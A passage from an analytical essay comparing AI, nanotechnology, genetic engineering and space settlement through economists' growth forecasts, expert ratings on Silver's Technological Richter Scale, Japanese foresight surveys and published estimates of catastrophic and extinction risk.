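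An economy growing at 3.5 percent a year doubles in 20 years, compared with 28 years at 2.5 percent. In the economists' rapid case, US output in 2050 would be 25 percent larger than in their overall forecast. The Cobb–Douglas formula gives about the same gain for a tenfold improvement in *manufacturing*. Yet the economists were considering machines that do most human work, and Hanson expected an economy with such machines to double in weeks.

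Most of their reasons were about delay. They often pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also cited an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. Some thought mass unemployment or unrest could hold back growth in the rapid case.

Karger and colleagues also found that disagreement about what capable AI would do to the economy explains more of the spread in long-run forecasts than disagreement about how good AI will become. Better evidence about the date of AGI would therefore leave much of the spread unresolved.

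The survey has some weaknesses as a guide. Only about 3 percent of the experts invited completed it, and just two of the economists came from the group chosen for being well known. A median also doesn't show extreme forecasts, and some AI experts forecast growth well above 10 percent a year, the highest value the pooled results could show. But the economists had good reason to start from past growth rates, which have been remarkably stable in the United States even as cars, computers and the internet arrived.

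### The dispute over explosive growth

Daron Acemoglu, an economist who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, made one of the lowest estimates of AI's effect. His paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) uses the same basic idea as the share test. He multiplied the share of the economy that AI would affect within ten years by the saving on each affected task:

1. AI could help with about 20 percent of tasks, weighted by their value.
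2. Companies would find it profitable to use AI for about 23 percent of those, which leaves 4.6 percent of all tasks.
3. On those tasks, AI would cut total costs by about 14 percent.

The product is a gain in total factor productivity of about 0.66 percent over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

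The multiplication in Acemoglu's estimate is sound for small changes, so the result depends on the inputs, which describe AI's abilities around 2023 and its profitable use over one decade. If companies used AI for all the tasks in the first step, the gain would be 2.9 percent. If AI could halve the cost of half of all tasks, the gain would be about 25 percent, or more than 2 percent a year. The estimate is therefore useful evidence about the near future but provides little evidence about AGI.

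Other economists used similar methods and got larger estimates. Karger and colleagues report that, for the same kind of productivity, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, and Filippucci and colleagues estimated 0.25 to 0.6. The highest of these is almost 20 times Acemoglu's figure, mostly because the economists made different assumptions about how many tasks companies can profitably automate.

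The case for explosive growth assumes AI that can replace labour broadly. When capital can do the work of people, more capital produces more output, which pays for more capital. Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, published by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), defines explosive growth as more than 30 percent a year, which would double the economy in under three years. Davidson also argues that because growth has sped up greatly over human history and nobody fully understands why, we should assign some probability to it speeding up again.

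*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews the theoretical models. In some of them, AI automates research as well as production, so the economy gets both more machines and better ideas, and growth keeps accelerating. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50 percent if someone builds AI that can broadly replace human labour.

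The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that, in such models, growth can stay fast forever only if doubling all the machines exactly doubles output. If output rises even slightly less than that, diminishing returns eventually bring growth back down, and if it rises slightly more, output accelerates toward infinity.

This is a good reason to distrust forecasts of endless growth, but a weaker reason to distrust forecasts of a very large burst. Suppose output rises with the 0.9 power of capital, so that doubling the machines raises output by 87 percent. If capital starts out growing at 50 percent a year, it will still be growing at 25 percent after it has increased a thousandfold. With a power of 0.6, its growth would have fallen to about 3 percent by then. The outcome depends on how quickly land, minerals and energy run short, and economists have little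 evidence about that because no economy has expanded its capital so fast.

The bottleneck objection is harder to answer. The economists Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that essential tasks which are hard to improve can hold back growth, however well machines do the rest. Farming, for example, became far more productive over two centuries, but its share of output in rich countries shrank to a few percent, so further improvements in farming now hardly affect total output there.

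How much this limits AI depends on how much work remains for people. With fixed proportions, if machines did 95 percent of everything for free, output could rise 20-fold before the remaining 5 percent held it back. At 99 percent, the limit would be 100-fold. If machines did only the non-physical half of labour, it would be 1.5-fold. Robots therefore matter a great deal, because AGI that could not build, carry or nurse might leave the economy short of physical labour. AGI that quickly designed good robots would remove that shortage.

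Even the limit of 1.5 is a larger effect than the economists' median. If the rise took 20 years, it would add about 2 percentage points a year to growth, while the economists' rapid case adds only one point to their overall forecast. They were told to assume capable robots as well, so they must expect either that companies will keep using people for much of the work for decades after machines could do it as cheaply, or that other problems will cancel much of the gain.

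## Measuring size by experts' ratings of importance

Some large changes, such as the invention of nuclear weapons, barely register in GDP. Another way to measure size is to ask people for a single overall rating of a technology's importance. Such a rating can include effects that have no price, but it depends on who gives it and what they take "important" to mean.

### The Technological Richter Scale

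The statistician and writer Nate Silver proposed a scale for these judgements in his book *On the Edge* (2024). Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the definitions of all ten levels in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*. Levels 1 to 5 run from a half-formed idea to a product that matters only in its own category, such as a leading brand of windscreen wiper. Any technology that might change the world would rank above level 5.

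| Level | Meaning | Silver's examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | A contender for technology of the year | Post-it notes (6.0), the VCR (6.8 or 6.9) |
| 7 | A leading invention of its decade | Credit cards (low 7), social media (high 7) |
| 8 | A contender for technology of the century | Cars, electricity, the internet |
| 9 | One of the most important inventions ever | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
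| 10 | The start of a new epoch for the planet | AI taking control from humans |

Silver borrowed two properties from the earthquake scale. Each level is ten times as large as the one below, and larger events are rarer, so Level 6 inventions occur about ten times as often as Level 7 inventions.

Together, these two rules imply that every level contributes the same total amount of change. Over a thousand years, roughly a hundred inventions at Level 7 would add up to as much change as ten at Level 8 or one at Level 9. Nobody has checked this against history, and Silver's own examples don't fit it well. Cars, electric power and the internet, all Level 8, came into use within about 120 years, when the rules predict only about one such invention per century.

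### Disputed placements

Silver put blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, in the 7s. Mowshowitz objected that this makes it more important than the microwave oven, which Silver put at 6. Mowshowitz polled his followers on blockchain against several Level 6 inventions, and it lost so badly that he moved it to a low 6 at best. He also cited an estimate by the chatbot Claude that microwaves have saved people time worth $4.5 trillion, while all cryptocurrencies together were worth about $2 trillion. That comparison is shaky because the first figure is a benefit to users and the second is the price of an asset. He is probably right about blockchain, but the disagreement suggests that two careful people can differ by a whole level, which is a factor of about ten.

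They also disagree about credit cards, which Silver considers a low 7 and Mowshowitz a plausible 8.

Silver calls nuclear weapons an odd case and puts them at Level 9 because they were the first invention that could have destroyed humanity. Unlike his placement of electricity, this one rests largely on what could happen rather than on what has happened. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone put nuclear weapons below electricity. Silver's scale has no rule about whether to count disasters that haven't happened, so neither order is a mistake. Anyone who uses the scale to compare AI with space settlement needs to choose such a rule first, because much of the case for the importance of both concerns possible catastrophes.

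### The panel's ratings of AI

The Forecasting Research Institute used Silver's scale to ask how large AI's impact will be by 2040. When the project began in 2025, its panel had about 340 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and staff of AI companies. It also had 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Participants divided their probability among the scale's levels in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026.

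In the second round, the experts on average gave 35 percent to Level 8, 24 percent to Level 9 and 11 percent to Level 10. The superforecasters gave almost the same answers, at 34, 23 and 8.5 percent. The next table includes only people who took part in both rounds, so changes in the panel's membership can't explain the rise in the mean level.

| Group | Mean level, 2025 | Mean level, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
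| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The comparison included 264 experts and superforecasters. The share of experts who considered Level 8 the most likely outcome grew from 38 to 53 percent, and the most common choice among superforecasters moved from Level 7 to Level 8. Although forecasts rose overall, 11 percent of participants lowered theirs by more than one level, while 15 percent raised theirs by more than one.

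These ratings combine the chance that AI becomes very capable by 2040 with the effect it would then have. The same panel's median date for AGI is 2050, so one expert might choose Level 8 because they expect AGI to come too late to matter by 2040. Another might expect AGI in 2030 but choose Level 8 because they think society will absorb it slowly. These two experts would give very different answers about AI's effects by 2100.

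Mowshowitz doubts that AI would stay at Level 9. In 2024 he thought that existing AI would reach Level 8 even if progress ended, and that any substantial advance beyond the next generation would soon lead to machines smarter than people, which he puts at Level 10. If he is right, much of the panel's 24 percent for Level 9 covers cases in which AI is still moving toward Level 10. The panel might reply that institutions and physical bottlenecks could hold AI at Level 9 for decades.

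### The averaging problem

A mean level of about 8 suggests the experts expect AI to be about as important as electricity. But the levels are logarithms, so averaging them gives a very different answer from averaging the sizes they stand for. If a Level 8 technology has a size of 1, a Level 9 technology has a size of 10 and a Level 10 technology has a size of 100.

| Level | Experts' probability | Size | Probability × size |
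| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 or below | 30% | 0.1 or less | 0.03 or less |
| 8 | 35% | 1 | 0.35 |
| 9 | 24% | 10 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 11% | 100 | 11 |
| All levels | 100% | | about 13.8 |

The expected size is about 13.8 times that of electricity, which corresponds to Level 9.1. Level 10 accounts for 80 percent of the total, although the experts consider it much less likely than Level 8. If they lowered its probability from 11 to 10 percent, the expected size would fall by 1, which is the expected size of a technology certain to reach Level 8.

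The 11 percent is an average across experts. If a tenth of them gave Level 10 a 90 percent chance and everyone else gave it 2 percent, the average would be 10.8 percent. Most of the expected size would then come from the opinions of that tenth.

The result also depends on the factor of ten, which Silver chose by analogy with the earthquake scale. Each step on that scale means waves ten times as large but about 32 times as much energy.

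| Size of each step | Expected size (Level 8 = 1) | Share from Level 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 times | 2.1 | 47% |
| 10 times | 13.8 | 80% |
| 32 times | 121 | 93% |

No measurement shows which factor is right, so the panel's answers are weak evidence about how much change to expect on average, though they are reasonable evidence about which outcomes experts find likely.

The problem is worse for unlikely technologies. On Silver's scale, a 1 percent chance of Level 10 has the same expected size as a certain Level 8, the level of electricity. Atomically precise manufacturing has a 4 percent chance of arriving by 2040. Its expected size is four times that of a new invention certain to match electricity if it would be a Level 10 technology, but only 0.4 times if it would be a Level 9. Two readers of Silver's definitions could easily disagree about which level it belongs to, and so rank the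 two technologies differently.

Averaging the levels instead means that an unlikely technology can hardly ever rank high. Suppose the manufacturing method counts as Level 4, an invention that someone pays for, if it fails and Level 10 if it succeeds. Its mean level is then only 4.24. Ranking by expected size has the opposite fault, since an unlikely technology can outrank almost anything if its supporters claim a high enough level.

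Comparing the chances of reaching a stated level is safer. By the experts' figures, AI has a 35 percent chance of reaching Level 9 or higher by 2040. Nanotechnology's chance can't be much more than 4 percent if only its strong form would qualify. This ranking doesn't depend on the factor of ten, though it treats Level 9 and Level 10 as equally good or bad.

Even so, the panel has rated only AI. If another group rated genetic engineering, any difference between its score and the panel's 8.06 for AI could come from the raters as much as from the technologies.

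### Japan's foresight surveys

Japan has surveyed experts about many fields at once since 1971. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), a government research institute, repeats the survey about every five years. The survey is mainly meant to inform the government's plans for science and technology (Kurogi, 2025, *第12回科学技術予測調査*).

The surveys use a two-round Delphi method and ask about both importance and date. In 2019 NISTEP asked about 702 topics in seven fields. 6,697 people took part in the first round, and 5,352 took part in the second after seeing the first-round results. Respondents rated each topic's importance and chose the period in which it would become technically possible, mostly from five-year bands, or answered that it never would.

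The most recent survey had about 836 topics and looked ahead to 2055, according to NISTEP's *第12回科学技術予測調査（デルファイ調査・第１回アンケート）へのご協力のお願い* (2024). Koiwai (2026), in *融境・超境による共生 2050年の未来社会予測*, reports that more than 4,700 experts took part. On an importance index from 0 to 2, these topics came top:

1. Reusing more of the resources that go into making batteries (1.95)
2. Managing urban floods caused by sudden heavy rain (1.89)
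3. Predicting when a river levee will fail (1.87)
4. Keeping intruders out of infrastructure, cars and connected devices (1.85)
5. Forecasting weather and disasters in fine detail (1.81)

This list does not include the strong form of any of the four technologies compared here. Its topics are useful for solving Japanese problems, and most would improve something that already exists.

Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025), in *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, searched nearly 10,000 topics from all twelve surveys and found 122 that mention artificial intelligence. The scores below, out of 100, include those for some uses of AI in space, breeding and materials, which are the closest these topics come to the other three technologies.

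| Topic | Survey | Importance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robots that work in space | 1987 | 90 |
| AI that creates jobs and halves working hours | 2025 | 86 |
| AI that finds and proposes new materials | 2025 | 82 |
| AI that helps manage crops and soil | 2025 | 82 |
| General-purpose AI at or above expert level | 2025 | 79 |
| Measures to prepare for AI that surpasses humans | 2025 | 78 |
| AI that forms hypotheses and tests them | 2025 | 72 |
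| Much faster breeding with AI and big data | 2019 | 69 |
| Remote and AI medical care for people in space | 2019 | 67 |

In the 2025 survey, a system for managing farms scored higher than an AI that could match experts in general. It also scored ten points higher than an AI that could do science by itself, which might well count as transformative under Karnofsky's definition. Respondents were rating how much each topic mattered for the future they wanted for Japan, where farmers are ageing and have too few successors, so they did not necessarily think that farm software would change the world more.

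Genetics and nanotechnology are harder to follow through the surveys because the surveys' fields have changed. Nanotechnology and materials formed one of 13 fields in NISTEP's *The 8th Science and Technology Foresight Survey Summary* (2005). By 2019 the nearest field was "materials, devices and processes", and space shared a field with the oceans, the Earth and basic science. The word "nanotechnology" disappeared from the list because of how organisers sorted the topics. Its disappearance fits nanotechnology's decline in futurists' rankings but is not evidence that experts rated the research lower.

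### Who chooses the topics and who answers

Experts can rate only the topics that organisers give them. The number of AI topics in the Japanese surveys fell from 14 in 1992 to one in 2005 and none in 2010, then rose to 29 in 2019 and 44 in 2025. Kishimoto and Tomizawa link the two peaks to periods of excitement about AI. The 2010 survey came two years before the breakthrough in image recognition that began the present boom, though it may have covered related work under other names.

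Open questions avoid this problem. In three surveys between 2020 and 2023, NISTEP also asked members of its expert network to name technologies themselves. From the second survey on, it separated technologies the experts expected to see from those that might prove impossible but would bring great change if they worked. Kurogi reports that the surveys drew more than 2,300 answers in total. AI came up especially often, including among experts from other fields.

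Recent events also affect ratings. A lightweight sensor for detecting infections scored 1.00 for importance in 2019 and 1.44 in 2021, after the COVID-19 pandemic began. Koiwai notes that only one of the latest top five, protection against intruders, had been in the top ten in 2021. A technology's importance over 30 years is unlikely to change that much in a few years, so the ratings partly measure what worries people at the time.

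The choice of respondents matters too. NISTEP started with a network of about 2,000 experts in 2019, then sought more through about 80 organisations, business groups and a database of researchers. Specialists tend to answer about their own field, so the people who rate space topics may differ from those who rate AI, and each group could think its own work the most important. Within the American panel, experts' professions made little difference to their forecasts about AI, but all of them had agreed to join a project about AI. The public's mean rating was 0.8 levels lower than the experts', a factor of more than six on Silver's scale.

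Repeating the questions doesn't remove such biases. In *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, Yokoo and Koshiba found that a second round brought experts' answers closer together, especially on dates. For about 20 percent of topics, the expected date also shifted later by two or three years. People may converge because they have learned something from the group, or because they dislike disagreeing with it.

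Wording can change what an answer means. The 2019 Japanese question about importance concerned Japan, while the question about dates concerned the first success anywhere in the world. Multiplying importance by the chance of arrival would therefore mix a national benefit with a global date. A pleasant description may also raise a score. Two topics describe a large fall in human work, but a 2025 topic about AI creating jobs and halving working hours scored 86, while a 2019 topic about a society in which AI is widespread and 30 percent of working-age people do not work scored 62. Different people answered in the two years, however.

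The Forecasting Research Institute had a similar problem with another question about AI. It first reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. It corrected this in November 2025, because the question had asked what share of the panel would later choose "rapid" as the best description. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23 percent of the panel to call it rapid, would have given the same answer as one who saw a 23 percent chance that the whole panel would call it rapid.

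A fair survey of the four technologies would describe each milestone in the same neutral way and ask the same people about all four, most of whom should work in none of the four fields. It would first ask how likely each technology is to arrive by a fixed date, and then how likely each level of impact would be if it did. It would also need to tell respondents whether to count disasters that could have happened but did not, because otherwise they would disagree even about the importance of an existing technology such as nuclear weapons.

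## Measuring size by the risk of catastrophe

A score on Silver's scale combines a technology's benefits with the disasters it might cause. Some researchers measure only the disasters, by estimating the chance that each technology will cause a catastrophe before a certain date. This lets them compare very different technologies on the same scale. For example, they can estimate how likely an engineered virus or a superintelligent machine is to kill everyone by 2100.

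This measure also suits people who care most about the distant future, as Bostrom does in *Astronomical Waste* and *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. They will worry more about a 1 percent chance of extinction than about a technology that fails to raise output.

Like the panel's ratings of AI, a risk estimate already includes the chance that the technology arrives. A 3 percent chance of extinction from AI could therefore mean that AGI is almost certain to arrive but very unlikely to cause extinction, or that it is unlikely to arrive but would probably cause extinction if it did.

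### Extinction, existential catastrophe and mass death

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. A world dictatorship that never fell could qualify even if nobody died. A disaster can kill many people without being existential. The Second World War, for example, killed about 3 percent of the world's population, and the population was growing again within a few years.

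Forecasters mostly ask about deaths, because people can count them. Three thresholds come up often:

- A catastrophe kills at least 10 percent of the people alive within five years, which would now mean about 820 million deaths.
- A near extinction kills at least 95 percent within 25 years. About 410 million people would survive, roughly as many as lived in the fifteenth century.
- Extinction, in the largest forecasting tournament on the subject, includes any fall in the population to below 5,000.

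### Five sets of estimates

For *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008), Sandberg and Bostrom asked people at a conference in Oxford for their best guesses of the chances of various disasters before 2100. They called the survey informal and warned readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They also left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, so their medians may be too high.

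In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. He warned that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and tried to persuade one another. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives separate medians for superforecasters and AI specialists. The organisers asked about engineered pathogens in a separate survey without discussion, because they worried that written arguments might give someone dangerous ideas, according to Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

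Volunteers on Metaculus have been forecasting the causes of a possible catastrophe since 2018. Tamay (2021) collected the results in *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* and later updated them to September 2023. His figures give more weight to forecasters with better records.

The newest estimates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The institute's AI panel answered questions between 19 May and 10 June, and gave separate long-run estimates for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030.

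Only rows with the same letter in the next table ask about nearly the same outcome, so figures with different letters are not comparable.

| Estimate | Outcome | AI | Engineered pathogens | Nanotechnology |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | A: extinction by 2100 | 5% | 2% | 5% (weapons), 0.5% (accident) |
| Tournament specialists, 2022 | A | 3% | 1% | Not asked |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | A | 0.38% | 0.01% | Not asked |
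| Ord, 2020 | B: existential catastrophe by 2120 | 10% | 3.3% | No separate figure |
| Metaculus, 2023 | C: near extinction by 2100 | 3.39% | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Tournament specialists, 2022 | D: 10% die within five years, by 2100 | 12% | 3% | Not asked |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | D | 2.13% | 0.8% | Not asked |
| Metaculus, 2023 | D | 6.16% | 1.52% | 0.02% |
| AI panel, 2026 | E: as D, if AI progress is rapid | 10% | Not asked | Not asked |
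| AI panel, 2026 | F: as D, if AI progress is slow | 2% | Not asked | Not asked |

The ranking of risks can depend on the number of deaths used as the threshold. In the 2008 estimates, engineered pandemics were the most likely of these technologies to kill at least a million people, at 30 percent, followed by nanotechnology weapons at 25 percent and AI at 10 percent. AI and nanotechnology weapons tied as the most likely to cause extinction. The 2022 superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

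This happens because people think some disasters are more likely than others to leave survivors. In 2008 the median estimate of the chance that AI would kill at least a billion people was 5 percent, the same as the estimate that it would kill everyone. For engineered pandemics, the estimates were 10 percent for a billion deaths and 2 percent for extinction. A virus might never reach the last survivors on a remote island, whereas many of the people who worry about AI imagine a machine that would keep killing until no one was left.

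The 2026 panel gave no overall estimate for AI, but its figures can be weighted by the probabilities that economists gave the three cases in the growth survey. If the risk under moderate progress lies between the panel's figures of 2 and 10 percent, this gives an overall chance of about 3 to 7 percent that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100. The estimate is rough because it combines medians and averages from two different groups.

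### How nanotechnology fell from first place

At the 2008 conference, nanotechnology was at least as frightening as AI because, as Bostrom (2009) wrote, molecular nanotechnology might lead to weapons far more destructive than hydrogen bombs or germs. Phoenix and Treder (2008), in *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk*, traced the danger mainly to how easily people could obtain and misuse molecular manufacturing. A factory that can copy itself could also make weapons very quickly.

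By 2020 Ord had no separate line for nanotechnology in his table. He discussed it among other dangers, and he put the whole category of "other" human-made risks at 2 percent. The tournament's organisers didn't ask about it. On Metaculus, the estimated chance that nanotechnology would cause near extinction fell from 0.06 percent in June 2022 to 0.01 percent in September 2023, while the figure for AI doubled.

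New evidence about molecular factories can't explain the fall from 5 percent in 2008 to 0.01 percent in 2023. If the chance of reaching the milestone by 2100 is 20 percent, the 2008 figure implies that a molecular factory would lead to extinction through weapons one time in four, compared with one time in 2,000 for the 2023 figure. No result published between those years could justify such a change, and the most impressive laboratory work came later.

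Some of the risk once attributed to nanotechnology is now counted under AI. Hadshar reports that tournament participants listed "nanobots" among the means an AI might use to kill people, along with bioweapons and nuclear weapons. In 2008 someone might have counted the same scenario under nanotechnology. The 2008 survey also had two questions about nanotechnology and one about AI, which matters because people tend to give a danger a higher total probability when they consider its parts separately.

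AI now ranks first mostly because nanotechnology dropped out of the ranking. Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI have not clearly risen since 2008, when the median was 5 percent. The tournament's specialists gave 3 percent in 2022, although AI had improved enormously by then.

Metaculus's more recent figures are unstable. In October 2024, the public forecasts in its *Ragnarök Question Series*, which don't weight people by their records, put the chance of any catastrophe by 2100 at 30 percent. The chance that AI would be the cause if one occurred was 37 percent, and the chance that an AI catastrophe would become a near extinction was 57 percent that November. Multiplying the three gives a 6.3 percent chance of a near extinction caused by AI. By September 2025 the last figure had fallen to 30 percent, and by June 2026 AI's share of catastrophes was down to 25 percent. If the chance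 of any catastrophe stayed the same, the product would now be 2.3 percent. AI systems became much more capable over this period, so it is hard to see what forecasters could have learned to justify such a large fall.

Forecasters on the site also have little reason to be accurate about extinction. One joked that the best strategy is to give the lowest possible probability, because anyone who is wrong won't be around to lose points. One of Tamay's readers replied that hardly any of the forecasters will be alive in 2100 to collect their points.

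### Why specialists worry more than superforecasters

In the tournament, AI specialists put the risk of extinction from AI about eight times as high as superforecasters did. The specialists' figure for engineered pathogens was 100 times the superforecasters' figure. Four months of discussion and cash prizes for persuasive arguments changed few minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

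The gap between the superforecasters and the specialists comes mainly from disagreement about what AGI would do, rather than when it would arrive. After the tournament, Hadshar reports, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent. The specialists' rose from 2 to 6 percent, which was still six times the superforecasters' figure. Sceptics argued that people in remote places would be hard to kill and that governments would fight back. Worried participants answered that an AI might invent weapons nobody has thought of and would only need to succeed once.

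The choice of experts probably explains part of the gap. The organisers recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk, and people who join such groups usually already think the risk is high. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long promoted work on these risks, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters. The 2026 panel's results support this explanation. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts as coming from industry, academia and policy. Their median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 10 percent even assuming rapid progress, while the tournament's specialists gave 12 percent without that assumption.

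The figures for pathogens come from even fewer people. Fourteen biorisk experts started, eight of them graduate students, and only seven answered the final survey. Williams also finds it odd that the experts put extinction from an engineered pathogen at 1 percent by 2100 when their median forecast was that no biological attack would kill more than 100,000 people by 2050. Superforecasters thought there was some chance of such an attack by 2050. The experts may have been thinking of later attacks, or of an AI releasing the pathogen, or they may not have checked their estimates against each other.

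Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) offer a psychological explanation in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that fitted their existing views, and did so more freely about the distant future because nobody could soon show they were wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

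This explanation applies to superforecasters too. Their record covers only short-range questions, and on the tournament's questions that have since resolved, neither group was clearly more accurate. The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk, and that skill might be a sign of good judgement. But superforecasters were better at it mainly because they could predict one another, and many of them know each other.

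A smaller study in 2023 brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, more than 150 times the sceptics' estimate of 0.12 percent. Neither group changed its estimate much. But when they considered the next thousand years and a wider range of severe harms, including very low well-being, their medians were much closer, at 40 and 30 percent.

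These small percentages may also depend on how people are used to thinking about probability. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes an experiment on the public. When researchers asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5 percent. When they asked for it as one in some number, and gave examples such as the odds of a lightning strike, the median was one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Experts and superforecasters should be less affected by how the question is asked, but nobody has tested by how much. Until someone does, the ranking of the risks is more reliable than the percentages.

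### What the measure leaves out

A technology that gave everyone 20 more years of healthy life would score zero on this measure. The measure also counts only the largest harms. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that, by 2050, AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Almost none of that probability comes from events that would kill a tenth of humanity.

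A technology can also lower risks from other sources. AI that designs vaccines in a day could make pandemics less dangerous, so its effect on total risk would be smaller than the risk it creates. People at the 2008 conference already disagreed about this. Some wanted governments to avoid funding AI and nanotechnology, while others wanted crash programmes so that responsible people would have these technologies first and could use them against other dangers.

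Here too, it can be unclear which technology to hold responsible. If someone uses an AI to design a virus, a forecaster could count the deaths under AI, under biotechnology or under both. In the 2026 survey, the median expert attributed about two thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid. Those who gave AI a larger share argued that it is becoming involved in every way a disaster could happen. On that reasoning, AI's share will grow simply because people use it for more things, much as electricity now plays some part in nearly every industrial accident.

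The measure also favours technologies whose dangers specialists already study. Organisers can easily recruit specialists on AI and pandemics, and they ask about the risks those specialists study. On Metaculus, 468 people had forecast AI's share of catastrophes by June 2026, but only 183 had forecast nanotechnology's by the previous November. An empty cell in the table therefore means that nobody asked about that risk, and it shouldn't be read as a low risk.

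The risk figures for genetic engineering all concern engineered germs, which can be made without editing embryos or producing children with higher IQs. They measure the danger of a technology that people already have in a weak form, so they can't be used to rank inherited enhancement.

### Would settling space make humanity safer?

Space settlement has no column in the table because its supporters claim that it would *reduce* the risk of extinction. They argue that people in a self-sustaining city on Mars could survive a catastrophe that killed everyone on Earth.

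How much a settlement would lower the risk of extinction depends on when it is ready and which disasters it would survive. The tournament's experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 6 percent, about half of it from AI. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a self-sustaining settlement is ready by 2080, and that a quarter of the risk comes after that. Suppose also that the settlement would survive everything except a hostile AI, which could reach Mars by radio or rocket. It would then lower the risk of extinction before 2100 by about 0.08 percentage points (6% × 10% × 25% × 50%). Most of the protection it offers would come in later centuries.

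Shelters on Earth could provide some of the same protection sooner. People at the 2008 conference suggested building refuges, and a well-stocked one on a remote island could keep people alive through a pandemic at a tiny fraction of the cost of a city on Mars. Afterward, the survivors could walk outside and plant crops. A refuge would help less if a disaster ruined the whole planet, but the Weinersmiths argue that even then Earth would usually be the better home.

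The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that large-scale space settlement would make extinction more likely. He starts with the ballistic missile, which he considers the most important product of the space age. It travels through space and can deliver a nuclear weapon to another continent in about half an hour. Histories of space exploration usually leave missiles out, so they make space look more peaceful than it has been.

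Deudney expects settlement to create further dangers. Independent worlds could arm against one another, with no common government to stop them. Their people might change so much, through genetic engineering or natural selection, that they no longer felt loyalty to humans on Earth. A treaty against dangerous AI or self-copying machines would be hard to enforce on a colony millions of kilometres away. A single power that controlled the space around Earth might be able to impose tyranny on everyone below.

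His most striking example is that settlers who could move asteroids for mining could also steer one towards Earth. Ord put the natural risk of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet at about one in a million over the next century. If the ability to move large asteroids brought even a one in 100,000 chance that someone used them as weapons, it would create ten times as much risk as it could remove.

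Supporters of settlement can reply that missiles exist whether or not anyone lives on Mars, and that astronomers would probably see a diverted asteroid years before it arrived. A colony that imports its medicines and computer chips from Earth also has a strong reason to avoid a war. These replies are good for this century, when any settlement will be small, but weaker for the distant future that supporters describe, with many rich and independent worlds. Deudney recommends giving up on colonies and using space for things like monitoring the climate, tracking asteroids and checking compliance with arms treaties.

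The earliest danger would come from competition to settle space, which the Weinersmiths also fear. The tournament's experts put the risk of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55 percent. If a race for the best sites on the Moon raised that risk by more than about a seventh, the increase would outweigh the 0.08 percentage points of protection that a settlement offers by 2100.

Settlement looks worse if a catastrophe is defined as the death of at least 10 percent of humanity. Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4 percent chance of killing that many people, so the same one-seventh increase would add almost 0.6 percentage points. A city on Mars could not offset this, because it would keep humanity going without saving the people on Earth.

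## Checking the method against past forecasts

Comparing the four technologies depends on guesses about dates decades away, and some past guesses of this kind are now old enough to check. The closest earlier comparison is a Delphi survey that the RAND Corporation ran in 1963 and 1964, in which experts estimated when future events in space, biology and automation would happen.

### RAND's six panels

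For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) approached about 150 experts. Of these, 82 answered at least one questionnaire, and about half of those worked for RAND as staff or consultants. The study had six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention, and weapons. Each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart, typically with 14 or 15 replies per round.

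The experts suggested many of the events themselves. In the first round, the science panel listed 49 inventions that seemed both urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. In the second, each member estimated how likely each invention was to arrive in each of several periods, and Gordon and Helmer used these estimates to work out the year by which that member gave the invention an even chance. In the last two rounds, members saw how far the group agreed and gave reasons if their dates were unusually early or late.

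One item on the science panel's list was the correction of hereditary defects by molecular engineering.

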